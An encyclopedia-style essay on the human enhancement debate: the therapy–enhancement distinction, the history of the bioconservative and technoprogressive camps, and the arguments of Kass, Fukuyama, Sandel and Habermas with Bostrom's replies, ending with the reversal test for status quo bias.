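# Bioconservative, technoprogressive and technodevelopmental positions on governing new technology

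## Human enhancement and how the dispute over it began

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise a human capacity, such as memory, strength or lifespan, above its ordinary or healthy level. Since the 1970s people have disagreed about whether to do this, and the dispute has also been about who should govern powerful technology and on what grounds. Bioconservatives oppose altering human beings with technology, usually in the name of nature, dignity or equality. Technoprogressives support technological change, including enhancement by consent, provided that democratic bodies regulate it and its burdens and benefits are shared fairly. People who hold technodevelopmental positions treat the pace, direction and distribution of technological development as political matters that people can fight over or steer. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence because a machine that rivals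 human mental abilities raises the same questions, including who or what has rights and who should decide how fast a technology advances.

### What counts as enhancement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2025) restricts the word "enhancement" to biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. The literature on enhancement is about this narrower category, rather than everything that improves on what a person could otherwise do, such as glasses, music lessons and meditation, which hardly anyone objects to.

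Drugs are the most familiar example. Ritalin treats attention deficit disorder, but students without the disorder also take it to concentrate in exams. The usual genetic example is erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells. Around 2002 researchers were developing DNA that could be injected to make a kidney patient's own cells produce the hormone. A healthy cyclist could use the same injection to carry more oxygen to the muscles. In March 2002 the British professor Kevin Warwick had a chip implanted in his left arm to connect his nerves to a computer, partly to find out whether he could learn to sense infrared. These examples all appear in *Distinguishing Therapy and Enhancement* (2002), a staff paper from the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised President George W. Bush. Clinics can also screen embryos for hereditary disease, and parents can use similar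 techniques to choose a boy or a girl.

Each of these techniques serves the sick as well as the healthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there are no enhancement technologies as such, only enhancing uses. Surgery to strengthen an ankle, for example, is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive edge. A developer can nearly always point to some illness that a product would treat, so a rule against developing "enhancement technologies" would block very few products. The harder problem for regulators is how doctors and buyers use a product once it is on sale.

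An enhancement changes a particular trait rather than improving the whole person, and it often makes another trait somewhat worse. Whether the change is welcome can depend on the person's job. Faster reflexes might help a military pilot in combat but make an airline pilot more prone to error.

Some philosophers define enhancement much more broadly. A book review from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) quotes a definition that counts any change in a person's biology or psychology as an enhancement if it improves their chances of a good life in the circumstances. Under this definition, medical treatment is a kind of enhancement. The reviewer objects that good nutrition and moral teaching would also qualify, so the definition does not explain why enhancement is controversial. The narrower meaning at least identifies the disputed cases, though it depends on a distinction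 between treatment and enhancement that has its own problems.

### Two boys of the same height

Therapy restores health, while enhancement improves on it. Some people use this distinction to decide what doctors may do or what insurers should pay for. The standard test case goes back to a 1990 article by the physicians David Allen and Norman Fost. *Human Growth Hormone and the Measure of Man*, an essay in The New Atlantis, presents it through two nine-year-old boys, Nate and Carl. Both are three standard deviations below the average height for their age, shorter than all but one or two boys in a thousand, and doctors predict that both will grow to five feet. Nate is short because a brain tumour has left him without enough growth hormone. Carl produces the hormone normally but has short parents. Several years of injections, which cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year when the essay appeared, would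 add perhaps two to four inches to either boy's height. The question is whether Nate should get the injections and Carl should not.

The case for treating Carl and Nate alike is that Nate might have all the same complaints as Carl. Neither chose his height, and other children will tease both of them. The New Atlantis essay argues, however, that treating Nate repairs a fault in his body that can also harm his kidney function, blood pressure and sexual maturation, whereas Carl's body is working as it should and the injections would override it. The essay concedes that this difference does not settle the matter, because parents rightly do more for their children than keep them healthy.

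In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved growth hormone for healthy children in roughly the shortest one per cent, but in 2007 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) refused to do so. *A Disability Bioethics Reading of the FDA and EMA Evaluations* (Murano, 2020) examines the documents behind both decisions. The FDA had already approved the hormone for children with conditions such as Turner syndrome, a chromosomal disorder, in whom it treats the short stature but not the underlying condition. The agency reasoned that excluding healthy short children would be unfair, because they were "just as short, and just as deserving of treatment". The EMA's experts called such children healthy and described the purpose of treatment as cosmetic. They considered a gain of six or seven centimetres modest and worried about the long-term risk of tumours and diabetes.

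The two agencies largely agreed about the effects. The American figure for the height gain was seven centimetres, and neither agency had evidence that the hormone improved the children's psychological well-being. They differed over whether extra height is a benefit in itself, and over how much an unknown risk should count against it. The diagnosis could not settle these questions. Murano (2017) points out in *Medicalising short children with growth hormone?* that doctors diagnose children like Carl by measuring height and ruling out known diseases, which yields a statistical description but does not establish whether anyone ought to intervene. Some children with the diagnosis may have a mild hormone deficiency that the tests missed, so Carl could have the same kind of condition as Nate.

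Philosophers and doctors have tried to distinguish treatment from enhancement in several ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes problems with each. One way is to count as treatment whatever the medical profession's standards endorse. But doctors have long expanded the range of problems they consider medical, so their conventions exclude nothing on principle. Another is to define health as the functioning normal for a person's species, age and sex, and to call anything above that enhancement. Vaccines would then count as enhancement because they strengthen a healthy body's resistance, yet nobody wants to put them outside medicine. A defender can reply that treatment is whatever addresses a diagnosable disease, including one the person doesn't yet have. That definition includes vaccines, but it also gives doctors and drug companies a reason to discover new diseases.

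Even where the line between therapy and enhancement is clear, it does not track how well off people are. In *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, Nick Bostrom and Rebecca Roache imagine a woman whose mental ability falls from two standard deviations above average to one because of a neurological disease. Curing her is therapy, although she is above average even when ill. Raising someone from two standard deviations below average to one below is enhancement, although that person still ends up well behind her. The distinction therefore sometimes conflicts with the view that medicine should help the worse off first.

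The President's Council on Bioethics, which was deeply uneasy about enhancement, found the distinction between therapy and enhancement a useful starting point but inadequate for moral judgment. It thought that taking a drug merely to satisfy a desire might be harmless, while restoring a lost function might be a doubtful use of medicine, for instance if the aim was to let a man of sixty go on playing professional ice hockey. Supporters of enhancement also call the distinction dubious. So the two camps do not mainly disagree about where therapy stops, and the history of their dispute shows that other things divide them.

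### From the theologians to the President's Council

People hoped to remake the body long before they had the means. Condorcet, writing after the French Revolution, saw no limit to the perfection of human faculties, and in 1923 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane predicted genetic enhancement and artificial wombs. Supporters of the eugenics movement, including a number of progressives and socialists, backed involuntary sterilisation, and after the Second World War people associated any talk of improving human heredity with eugenics.

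*TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement* (Hughes, 2009) traces what happened next. James Hughes is a party to the dispute and was then executive director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He tells the story as a contest between the Enlightenment and its enemies, and his account is more useful for dates and alliances than for people's motives.

He traces the modern argument to two American theologians. In 1974 Joseph Fletcher, an Episcopalian, argued that people have both a right and an obligation to control their own genetics. Paul Ramsey disagreed, and the two also clashed over cloning, abortion and the care of the dying. The debate was then largely among scholars, except on abortion. After the Supreme Court's decision in Roe v. Wade in 1973, great numbers of Christian activists joined the argument about the moral standing of embryos.

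Jeremy Rifkin, a former socialist activist, saw that the new biology could bring together people who agreed about little else. In the late 1970s he set up the Foundation on Economic Trends to oppose the redesign of living things for profit. He then united Catholic conservatives with feminists against surrogate motherhood, and environmentalists with the Christian right against genetic engineering and patents on DNA. In 2001, after two decades of building such alliances, he wrote that biotechnology was weakening old political allegiances.

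In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Governments now had to consider whether to ban human cloning, which until then had been a subject mainly for theologians and novelists.

President Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics in November 2001 and made Leon Kass its chairman. Kass, a physician and philosopher at the University of Chicago, had opposed in vitro fertilisation as well as cloning. Hughes calls the appointment a concession to the religious right and says that Kass stacked the Council with conservatives. The membership only partly supports this. It included the conservative columnist Charles Krauthammer and the legal philosopher Robert George, but also the biologist Elizabeth Blackburn, the geneticist Janet Rowley and the political philosopher Michael Sandel,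 whose objections to enhancement do not come from the right. An admiring article in the Claremont Review of Books says instead that President Clinton's commission, made up largely of scientists and physicians, had produced informative but bland reports, and that a Council with more non-scientists could ask broader questions.

The President's Council on Bioethics sent the president its report on enhancement, *Beyond Therapy*, in October 2003, after discussing the subject in twenty-two public sessions. The report examines the wishes for better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls. It leaves aside coercion by governments and concentrates on what free people would willingly do to themselves and their children, which the Council considered the harder problem. No earlier national commission had treated the subject. The report is an ethical inquiry and does not claim to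 survey the research, and its preface warns that not every member shared every concern in it. Still, it gave official standing to worries that had been discussed mostly by academics.

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist and a member of the Council, had already published *Our Posthuman Future* in 2002, a warning that biotechnology could alter human nature and so undermine political equality. Hughes credits the book with making Washington's conservative policy establishment take the subject seriously. On the left, the lawyers George Annas and Lori Andrews called in 2001 for a treaty that would make cloning and heritable genetic changes a crime against humanity, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben published *Enough* in 2003. That year Andrews and Nigel Cameron, a Christian conservative, brought together about a dozen prominent figures from each side in an institute that was largely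 defunct by the time Hughes wrote.

### How the camps got their names

Transhumanism, the oldest of the names now in use, is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay, and organised groups took it up in the 1990s. The earliest groups favoured free markets, while the World Transhumanist Association, founded late in that decade, also admitted social democrats. Hughes reports that progressives outnumbered libertarians two to one among self-described transhumanists in his own survey. The figure comes from within the movement, but it is evidence against treating transhumanism as another name for libertarianism.

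The other labels settled into their present use around 2004 and 2005. Hughes argued for what he called democratic transhumanism in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), and in 2005 Bostrom defended transhumanists against "bioconservatives". "Bioconservative" is still mostly a label that opponents apply. Hughes uses it for the Discovery Institute, known for its attacks on the theory of evolution, but also for Friends of the Earth and the disability-rights group Not Dead Yet, which are not usually grouped together. He distinguishes "left bioconservatives", whose objections to enhancement, "at least putatively", are mainly about inequality, commerce or eugenics rather than religion or tradition. The word roughly describes a conclusion about enhancement and does not indicate a person's politics or religion.

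Technoprogressives, by contrast, chose their own name. Dale Carrico, a lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley, gave "technoprogressive" its best-known definition, which ties support for new technology to regulation by accountable democratic authorities. Carrico emphatically does not regard himself as a transhumanist, but many others who use the term "technoprogressive" do, including Hughes. For them, it has largely replaced "democratic transhumanist".

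No organised school calls itself technodevelopmental. The adjective is Carrico's, and he applies it to anything concerning the politics of the pace, direction and distribution of technological change. The sociologist Ya-Wen Lei uses a similar word, techno-developmentalism, more narrowly, for the doctrine of state-led national development driven mainly by science and technology.

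## Bioconservative arguments from disgust, human nature, giftedness and authorship

Bioconservatives believe that some changes to human bodies and minds would be wrong even if they were safe and everyone involved consented. This sets them apart from people who only want new drugs and procedures to be properly tested. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, counts Leon Kass, Francis Fukuyama, George Annas, Jeremy Rifkin and Bill McKibben among them. He says they fear that enhancement would undermine human dignity, or erode something valuable about being human that is hard to put into words or to weigh in a cost-benefit analysis.

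Few bioconservatives object to medicine. In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) writes that curing or preventing illness honours nature. Presenting *Our Posthuman Future* at the Carnegie Council in May 2002, Fukuyama called for steering technology towards therapy and away from "human redesign". Bioconservatives therefore rely on the distinction between therapy and enhancement, which has many difficulties.

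Bioconservatives disagree about why redesigning human beings would be wrong. On the religious view, human beings have dignity because God made them in his image, and to redesign them is to defy his will. In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama describes this view but instead follows Aristotle in arguing that what is right for people depends on the desires, purposes and traits they have by nature, which anyone can study without religious belief. Critics on the left ask who would do the redesigning and who would profit. Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, fears a "liberal eugenics regulated by supply and demand", in which parents buy traits for their children. Inequality is the most common complaint on the left, but Sandel thinks it misses the main question. Even if governments subsidised enhancement for the poor, people would still have to decide whether it was a good thing to want.

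### Whether the label fits

Ville Suuronen (2024) distinguishes two kinds of bioconservatism in *What is Bioconservatism?* He finds the first in Fukuyama, who defends a definite human nature, made up of the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species and come from genes, not the environment. He finds the second in Jürgen Habermas and, earlier, in the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who defend the conditions under which people can live freely among one another. Arendt denied that human beings have a "nature" at all.

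Arendt wrote *The Human Condition* soon after the launch of Sputnik, decades before anyone could edit a gene. She used "natality" to mean the human capacity to begin something new, which enters the world with each birth. She worried that scientists would replace the human being we have been given with a "future man" made by people. She also thought that if people became immortal, everything philosophers had written under the pressure of death would become ridiculous, and that immortality might not be worth this loss. She did not oppose machines, since she saw that automation could free people from labour. Still, it is a stretch to call her a bioconservative, because she died before that camp existed and her remarks on technology are as much about nuclear weapons and space travel as about biology. They give reasons for caution about remaking people but no position on any particular enhancement.

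The evidence is better for Habermas. Suuronen reports that in 2011, answering the philosopher Ian Hacking, Habermas said that nobody could call him a conservative in politics but that he would "happily" accept "bioconservative". Fukuyama fits the label most easily, because he derives the moral order from human nature, as conservatives traditionally have. Since the label fits the two men for different reasons, refuting Fukuyama does not refute Habermas, and the main arguments need to be examined separately.

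### Kass on repugnance

Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, an essay that first appeared in June 1997, a few months after the news of Dolly the sheep, argued for a ban on human cloning. Kass grants that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. But he thinks that in crucial cases the feeling expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully state. He reasons as follows:

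1. Some acts horrify people, such as incest between father and daughter even when both consent, and nobody can give an argument that fully accounts for the horror.
2. The horror is sound all the same. Nobody holds it against people that they cannot completely justify it.
3. So widespread repugnance is evidence that an act is wrong, even where the arguments against the act are incomplete.
4. Human cloning arouses this repugnance in believers and atheists, in scientists and in the man or woman in the street.
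5. Cloning is therefore presumably wrong, and the people who want to allow it must carry the burden of argument.

Incest is Kass's best case for a wisdom in disgust that people cannot express. The usual explanation, that inbreeding causes genetic defects, misses most of what horrifies people, who would feel the same about a couple unable to have children. Kass is right to distrust anyone who offers it as the full explanation. But people can put much of the rest into words. A father has had authority over his daughter all her life, which makes her consent doubtful. Later in the essay, Kass gives another reason, that the taboo keeps clear who is related to whom and stops the roles of parent and lover from mixing. It is uncertain how much these reasons leave for an inexpressible wisdom to explain. His list of horrors also includes rape and murder, where the harm to the victim is enough to explain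 the horror.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2009, objects that people have repeatedly done the right thing by overcoming their disgust. His examples include vaccination, dissection, caesarean sections and interracial marriage. He argues that repugnance is "habitually unreliable", not just wrong sometimes, as any moral sense is. He would discount it when its object is unfamiliar, when it involves bodily fluids or the inside of the body, when other people encourage the reaction, and when people soon get used to what disgusted them, as they did with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). He argues that human cloning meets all four conditions.

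Kass can maintain his objection to IVF. He thinks it began to turn procreation into manufacture, and he lists it among the practices whose familiarity has made people less resistant to cloning. But his position has become harder to defend. Bostrom points out that critics in the 1970s forecast severe psychological damage to children who learned that they came from a test tube, and that the forecast proved entirely false. Kass cannot similarly defend the disgust many people once felt at interracial marriage, which seemed to them self-evidently right but was wrong.

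Kass therefore needs some way to tell wise repugnance from prejudice. One possible test is how widely people share the feeling. Couples in interracial marriages did not share their neighbours' disgust, whereas Kass reports revulsion at cloning on all sides. He can also answer Caplan's last condition, because people get used to evils as well as to harmless novelties, so the fact that a reaction fades does not show that it was mistaken. Both replies have some force. But each gives a reason for trusting one feeling over another, and a critic can examine that reason without relying on the feeling, so repugnance is a good reason to examine a practice but a poor basis for judging it.

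Kass also makes arguments that a reader can weigh and accept without trusting disgust. He argues that the first attempts at cloning would be unethical experiments on the resulting child, since the scientists who made Dolly transferred 277 adult nuclei to get one live lamb. A cloned child would also have "a genotype that has already lived", and parents who chose it because of how the original turned out. Defenders of cloning answer that genes are not identity, but Kass points out that this is inconsistent with their insistence that nobody may clone a person without consent. If a clone of the actor Mel Gibson would share nothing important with him, it is hard to see what Gibson could complain of, except perhaps a breach of privacy.

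### Fukuyama's Factor X and Bostrom's reply on dignity

Fukuyama begins with a society in which nobody seems to suffer. Anyone can see what is wrong with George Orwell's *1984*, where the state tortures people. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* people are healthy and get what they want, so a reader who thinks that something has gone wrong must say what they have lost. Fukuyama's answer is that they have lost their human nature, and he expects the loss to be political as well as personal. He quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that most people were not born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few "booted and spurred" to ride them. Then he asks what will happen to political rights once breeders can produce both kinds. His argument has five steps:

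1. Equal political rights rest on a fact, that all human beings share a nature which gives them a higher moral status than the rest of the natural world.
2. This shared essence, which Fukuyama calls Factor X, has its source in the genes typical of the species.
3. Biotechnology could alter it in some people and leave others as they are.
4. People would then no longer share the thing that entitles them all to the same rights.
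5. Enhancement therefore threatens equal rights, including the rights of people who never use it.

In one of his scenarios for how this might come about, wealthy families routinely screen their embryos, and some add animal genes for endurance or resistance to disease. People can increasingly guess a young person's social background from looks and intelligence. Young people begin to suspect, in some cases correctly, that classmates who do badly are not fully human.

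According to a review in The Christian Century, Fukuyama's Factor X consists of reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. The reviewer agrees that rights need a basis in human nature but finds this list incomplete, and asks about faith, hope and love. A secular reader is more likely to notice that it leaves out newborn babies and people with advanced dementia, who do not reason or make moral choices, although Fukuyama wants every member of the species to have dignity. If Factor X is a set of working abilities, these people already lack it. But if belonging to the species is enough, a child with altered genes and human parents presumably belongs too.

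There is also a gap between the third step and the fourth. Most enhancements people discuss would add to the abilities on the list. Someone with a better memory still reasons, talks and falls in love. The argument is stronger against changes that would take something away, such as drugs that flatten emotions or the deliberate breeding of servile people.

Bostrom replies by distinguishing two meanings of "dignity". One is moral status, in particular a right to basic respect that nobody can take away. The other is excellence or nobility, which people have in very different degrees. He argues that posthumans, by which he means beings whose abilities far exceed those of present humans, could have dignity in both senses.

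Bostrom thinks Fukuyama assumes that there is a fixed amount of moral recognition, so that granting it to new kinds of person would exclude others. But Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to people who are not white, and could extend it again without taking it from anyone. Annas and Lori Andrews fear that posthumans and ordinary humans would enslave or slaughter one another, and this is part of their case for a treaty against heritable changes. Bostrom answers that societies already contain people of very unequal strength and intelligence. The tallest nine-tenths of a population could in principle gang up on the shortest tenth, but laws and institutions help prevent this. He also expects a continuous range of modified people rather than two distinct species.

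Kass fears for dignity in the sense of excellence. He cited *Brave New World* and predicted that man, having mastered his own nature, would end as "a contented cow". Bostrom objects that Huxley's characters are not enhanced. Their rulers deliberately stunt most of them, which is the opposite of what transhumanists propose, and he concludes that the best protection is to keep governments from making such choices. He accepts that some people might turn themselves into something worse, but argues that some people already live unworthy lives, and others try to persuade or educate them without taking away their right to choose. He adds that a hunter-gatherer might already regard city-dwellers with telephones and hospitals as posthuman, though nobody thinks city-dwellers have lost their dignity.

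Bostrom's reply is weakest in its appeal to history. Campaigners for women and for black people could argue that the supposed differences in reason or character were false, but the differences between enhanced and ordinary people would be real. Ordinary people would have to rely on laws that enhanced people, able to outthink them, might choose not to keep. Institutions can restrain the tallest nine-tenths of a population because no one among them is overwhelmingly stronger than everyone else. Bostrom himself allows for this exception, saying that anyone who proposed to create a being capable of taking over the planet would have a duty to ensure that it was humane. So Fukuyama's argument is a weak objection to a memory drug, but a serious one to enhancements that would create a very wide and heritable gap in ability.

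In a later essay for the magazine Foreign Policy, Fukuyama chose transhumanism as the world's most dangerous idea and asked whether its advocates really understand ultimate human goods, given that human beings are "miraculously complex" products of evolution. This suggests a more modest argument that needs no Factor X, namely that people who change one trait may not know what else depends on it. A response in Reason holds that striving to be more than human is itself human. That may be true, but a natural urge to change ourselves is not evidence that we know how to do it well. In a 2025 interview that *Public ideas* summarises, Fukuyama suggested that the power to alter living things may matter more in the long run than artificial intelligence.

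### Sandel on life as a gift

Sandel reaches his argument by discarding more familiar ones. Enhanced athletes would have an unfair advantage, but some athletes have always had better genes than others. Parents who all bought height for their children would start an arms race, but a government could tax the buyers and compensate the rest. He then supposes that an enhancement is safe and available to everyone, and asks why it might still be troubling. The usual answer is that drugs and altered genes take away the credit for effort. Sandel thinks the trouble lies almost at the other end, in a "drive to mastery" that leaves too little to chance. He argues that:

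1. People's talents are not wholly their own doing, however hard they work at them.
2. Those who keep this in mind have reason to be humble about success, to accept their children as they come and to share with the less lucky.
3. Enhancement, above all of one's children, expresses a wish to master what was given, and its spread would strengthen that wish.
4. The stronger the wish, the harder people would find it to see talents as gifts.
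5. They would then lose the humility and solidarity that depended on seeing talents that way, so they have reason to refrain even from enhancements that are safe and fair.

He illustrates the first step with two baseball players. Pete Rose made up for modest gifts with grit, while Joe DiMaggio played with effortless grace. If effort were all that mattered in sport, people would have no reason to admire DiMaggio. In family life, the same appreciation is what the theologian William F. May calls an "openness to the unbidden". People choose friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but they love their children without having chosen them.

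Vaccination, which already blurred the line between therapy and enhancement, is also a hard test for this argument because it looks like mastery over what nature gave. Sandel groups preventing illness with healing, as something that lets a child's natural capacities flourish. That is sensible, but the idea of a gift does not explain it, since susceptibility to measles is as much a part of what nature gives as a talent for music. Bostrom, answering a similar appeal by Kass, lists cancer, malaria and dementia among the gifts that people wisely refuse. Kass had seen part of the difficulty, remarking that nature made cockroaches as well as humans and that general gratitude for its gifts is not enough. Sandel needs a standard of health to say which gifts to keep, and this brings back the disputes over where therapy stops. He admits that a drug for the ordinary memory loss of old age would "straddle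 the line".

Nearly everyone allows parents to improve their children by hiring tutors, and defenders of enhancement ask why safe genetic changes should be any different. Most opponents look for a difference, but Sandel says there is not much of one, and that the resemblance counts against high-pressure child-rearing. He takes from May a distinction between accepting love, which affirms the child as he is, and transforming love, which seeks to improve him. Sandel thinks parents owe a child both, but that the anxious parents of his time have too much of the second.

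The answer is consistent, but it weakens his objection to enhancement by making the wrong a matter of degree, and the same sort of wrong as giving a child too many piano lessons. By his account, a couple who gave their daughter a slightly better memory, and loved her whatever she did with it, would have done nothing worse than a couple who hired a good teacher. He also does not say how much mastery is too much. This leaves him open to the reversal test, a way of checking whether people favour the present amount of something only because it is the present amount.

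Sandel can reply that he objects to the general practice, and that individual couples may be blameless. His strongest point is that once people can choose to enhance, they are held responsible for declining. A coach can now blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place, and may one day blame him for being too short. Sandel reports that on some professional teams, players already criticise anyone who takes the field without stimulants for "playing naked". Parents who declined to enhance a child would face the same reproach, so the practice would put pressure on people who did not want to take part.

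Sandel's prediction that enhancement would erode solidarity, which he calls "more speculative", is weaker. He compares solidarity with insurance, in which healthy people subsidise sick ones because nobody knows who will fall ill. If genetic tests could tell them, those with good genes would leave the pool. But the damage in this example comes from knowledge of genes, which tests could supply even if nobody enhanced anything. And a woman with engineered talents would not have earned them, because her parents would have chosen and paid for them, so she would have as much reason to feel lucky as an heiress. People might, however, lose sympathy for families who could have bought the same advantages and did not.

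### Habermas on authorship and equality

Sandel also rejects the complaint that designed children would lack autonomy, on the ground that no child chooses her own genes. Habermas offers a version of the complaint that concedes this. For him the important thing about ordinary genes is that no other person chose them either. He borrows from Arendt the thought that birth is a beginning which nobody controls, and he makes it a condition of feeling free:

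1. A free person must be able to regard herself as the undivided author of her own life.
2. An ordinary upbringing does not prevent this, because parents bring up a child through speech and reasons, which she can later dispute.
3. Genes that her parents chose for a purpose carry an intention that she can neither argue with nor undo.
4. Equals must also be able in principle to change places, and she can never design the person who designed her.
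5. To choose a child's genes in order to enhance her therefore threatens both her authorship of her life and her equality with the people who chose.

Habermas makes an exception for preventing extreme evils that almost anyone would want to avoid, because parents can presume that the child would agree. He also concedes that a child may adopt the parents' intention. A boy whose parents selected him for musical ability may love music and treat the talent as his own. Habermas worries about the boy who hates music, an outcome parents cannot rule out in advance.

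Bostrom replies that a girl whose parents selected her genes would have as much choice in life as if chance had selected them. She might have more, since health, intelligence and self-control add more options than they remove. She would be mistaken to feel trapped by her origin. Habermas can answer that chance has no intentions. A walker whose path is blocked by a fallen tree has the same routes left as one whose path is blocked by a neighbour's fence, but only the second has a grievance against somebody. This explains why a designed child might resent her parents, and why she and her parents might not stand as equals. It does not show that she is less free, because she has the same options whether her parents or chance selected her genes.

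Whether she would feel less free is a psychological question, and Habermas says only tentatively that people "cannot rule out" the harm. The failed forecasts about test-tube babies give us reason to want better evidence than that, although parents had not usually chosen those babies' traits.

The comparison with upbringing raises further problems. A child cannot dispute her first language, what her parents fed her, or the training that shaped her body before she could argue. Habermas holds that an adult can work through even a neurosis by analysing where it came from, but this is an optimistic view of what analysis can do. Genes may also be less final than he assumes. Bostrom, answering a similar argument from the philosopher Hans Jonas, points out that later generations would have better technology and could reverse changes they disliked.

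Bostrom also imagines that playing Mozart to pregnant women improved their children's musical talent. The child could not argue with this any more than with a gene, and it would express her parents' hopes just as plainly, but nobody would want to ban it. A defender of Habermas might reply that selected genes could fix much more about a child than music in the womb, but this makes the objection about how narrowly parents specify a life, whatever means they use. Habermas comes close to saying this when he objects to programming that commits a person to a "specific life-project". His argument is stronger against parents who clone somebody, or who select for a single talent at the expense of others, than against changes that would help in almost any life.

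The claim about equality has a similar problem. The relationship between parents and children is never quite symmetrical. Habermas replies that children outgrow their social dependence, and that merely owing their existence to their parents does not determine their qualities. But parents who remove a gene for a fatal disease also act on a child in a way the child cannot act on them, and he permits that. So presumed consent is what distinguishes the permitted cases from the forbidden ones. If parents may presume that a child would agree to escape a terrible disease, they can make a fair case for presuming that she would agree to a stronger immune system, and Habermas would have to show why she might reasonably refuse.

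### Which arguments could support a law

Any of the four arguments might persuade someone to refuse enhancement for themselves or their children. A law has to meet a higher standard, because it also binds people who find the argument unconvincing. Bostrom holds that a liberal democracy should normally interfere with people's choices about their own bodies and reproduction only when someone abuses that freedom to harm another person. He also cites the coercive eugenics programmes of the last century as a warning against giving a state power over these choices.

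Sandel's argument supports little beyond personal restraint. The fault he describes is an attitude, and a court could not easily tell hubris from ordinary parental care. A law against excessive mastery would also have to cover tutoring. His essay proposes no prohibition. The argument can still guide voluntary associations. A sports federation that exists to honour natural talent has a good reason to exclude altered athletes. A legislature could also protect solidarity without forbidding enhancement, for example by banning genetic discrimination in health insurance, which Sandel mentions the US Senate voted to do.

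Kass asks for the most legal restriction. He wants a permanent ban on producing children by cloning, international if possible and national at the least. As a precaution, he would also forbid cloned embryos for research, because nobody could be sure where they would end up. President Clinton's bioethics commission had recommended a ban in June 1997 on the ground that the technique was not yet safe, with a clause requiring Congress to review the ban after three to five years. Kass complained that this left no objection to cloning once it became safe. Yet safety is a reason that citizens who feel no disgust can accept. Repugnance alone might justify a temporary halt while people look for reasons of that kind. It is not an adequate basis for a permanent ban, because it would also have justified laws against interracial marriage when most people found such marriages repellent. Kass cites the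 laws against incest and polygamy as precedents, but legislators can defend those laws by pointing to the people whom the practices harm.

Fukuyama's argument could support legislation because it concerns the rights of people who never chose enhancement. He wants national and international institutions that can tell good uses of biotechnology from bad ones, and he looks for a middle ground between permitting everything and forbidding whole areas of research. To those who say that nobody can stop a technology, he answers that governments already restrict biological weapons and experiments on people who have not consented. Some people break these rules, but that is no more a reason to abandon them than robberies are a reason to legalise robbery. His reasoning would justify a law against breeding servile people or creating a small caste far above everyone else, but it would not apply to most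 drugs. Legislators who followed it would also have to act on a forecast, since the harm to equal rights would appear only after a great many people had changed.

Habermas's argument best supports a legal prohibition, because he objects to what one person does to another who cannot consent. According to Levy's review of *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas would have the law permit only interventions that prevent very serious congenital defects. The argument does not apply to adults who enhance themselves, a limit Sandel notes in all arguments from a child's autonomy.

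Such a law is awkward for Habermas, who had long held that philosophers in a society of many world-views should not say what a good life is. *Ruptured formalism*, a review in Radical Philosophy, objects that he now has to give up this restraint. He answers that he defends only a minimum. As Mary Varney Rorty summarises it, people must be able to see themselves as authors of their own lives, to meet others as persons of equal birth, and to want a society that protects everyone's decisions about how to live. Believers and unbelievers both need this minimum, so a law protecting it would not favour one creed over another.

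Bostrom would accept some laws of this kind. He thinks society may protect a future child from harmful genetic interventions, just as it overrides parents who neglect or abuse their children. He and Habermas disagree about whether parents harm a healthy and capable child merely by choosing some of her genes.

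## Whether resistance to enhancement is status quo bias

Supporters of enhancement suspect that many opponents find the case against it persuasive because they already prefer human beings as they are now and look for reasons afterwards. Status quo bias means preferring the present state of affairs only because it is the present one. Bostrom and Ord (2006) argue in *The Reversal Test* that this bias may account for much of the opposition to enhancement, especially the enhancement of intelligence.

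Their first piece of evidence is an experiment in which researchers gave one group of students decorated mugs for filling in a questionnaire and another group large bars of Swiss chocolate, then offered everyone a swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had. Because the researchers assigned the gifts at random, roughly half the students should have received the one they liked less, and far more should have wanted to trade.

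Bostrom and Ord admit that this does not prove a bias. A student may grow fond of a mug within minutes, and it is not irrational to keep something one is fond of. Fondness is less likely to explain the preferences of electricity customers in California, whom researchers asked about reliability and price. Of the customers who had very reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it, and 5.7 per cent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service. Of the customers who had the less reliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it, and 5.8 per cent wanted the more reliable service.

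Changing attitudes to reproductive technology might also reflect status quo bias. Bostrom compares two American polls in his slides *Genetic Interventions*. In 1969, 18 per cent of people said that they would use IVF if they were infertile. In 1978, after the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through IVF, 53 per cent said so. A prejudice against novelty may have weakened, but the public had also learned that IVF could produce a healthy baby, and changing one's mind because of new evidence is not bias. Polls and experiments like these give a reason to suspect status quo bias in opponents of enhancement, but they don't establish that it is there.

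### The reversal test

Suppose a woman believes that safely raising everyone's intelligence would make the world worse on the whole, perhaps because people would get bored more easily or invent deadlier weapons. To check her judgment for status quo bias, Bostrom and Ord would proceed as follows:

1. Ask her whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence by some safe method.
2. If she says yes, she has passed. She thinks people are already too clever, which is an unusual view but not a bias towards the present.
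3. If she says no, she is committed to thinking that the present level is better than those just above and just below it.
4. Ask her why the present level should be the best one.
5. If she has no good answer, suspect that she prefers this level because it is the one people happen to have.

Step four rests on an argument about probability. Let V(x) be the overall goodness of the consequences when average intelligence is x, and let c be the current level. The woman believes that V(c + d) and V(c − d) are both lower than V(c) for some small change d, which would make c a peak of the curve. Average intelligence could take a wide range of values, and only a few of them can be peaks. Anywhere else on the curve, a small step up or down would improve matters. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution and history had left humanity exactly on a peak, so anyone who believes they did should be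 able to say why.

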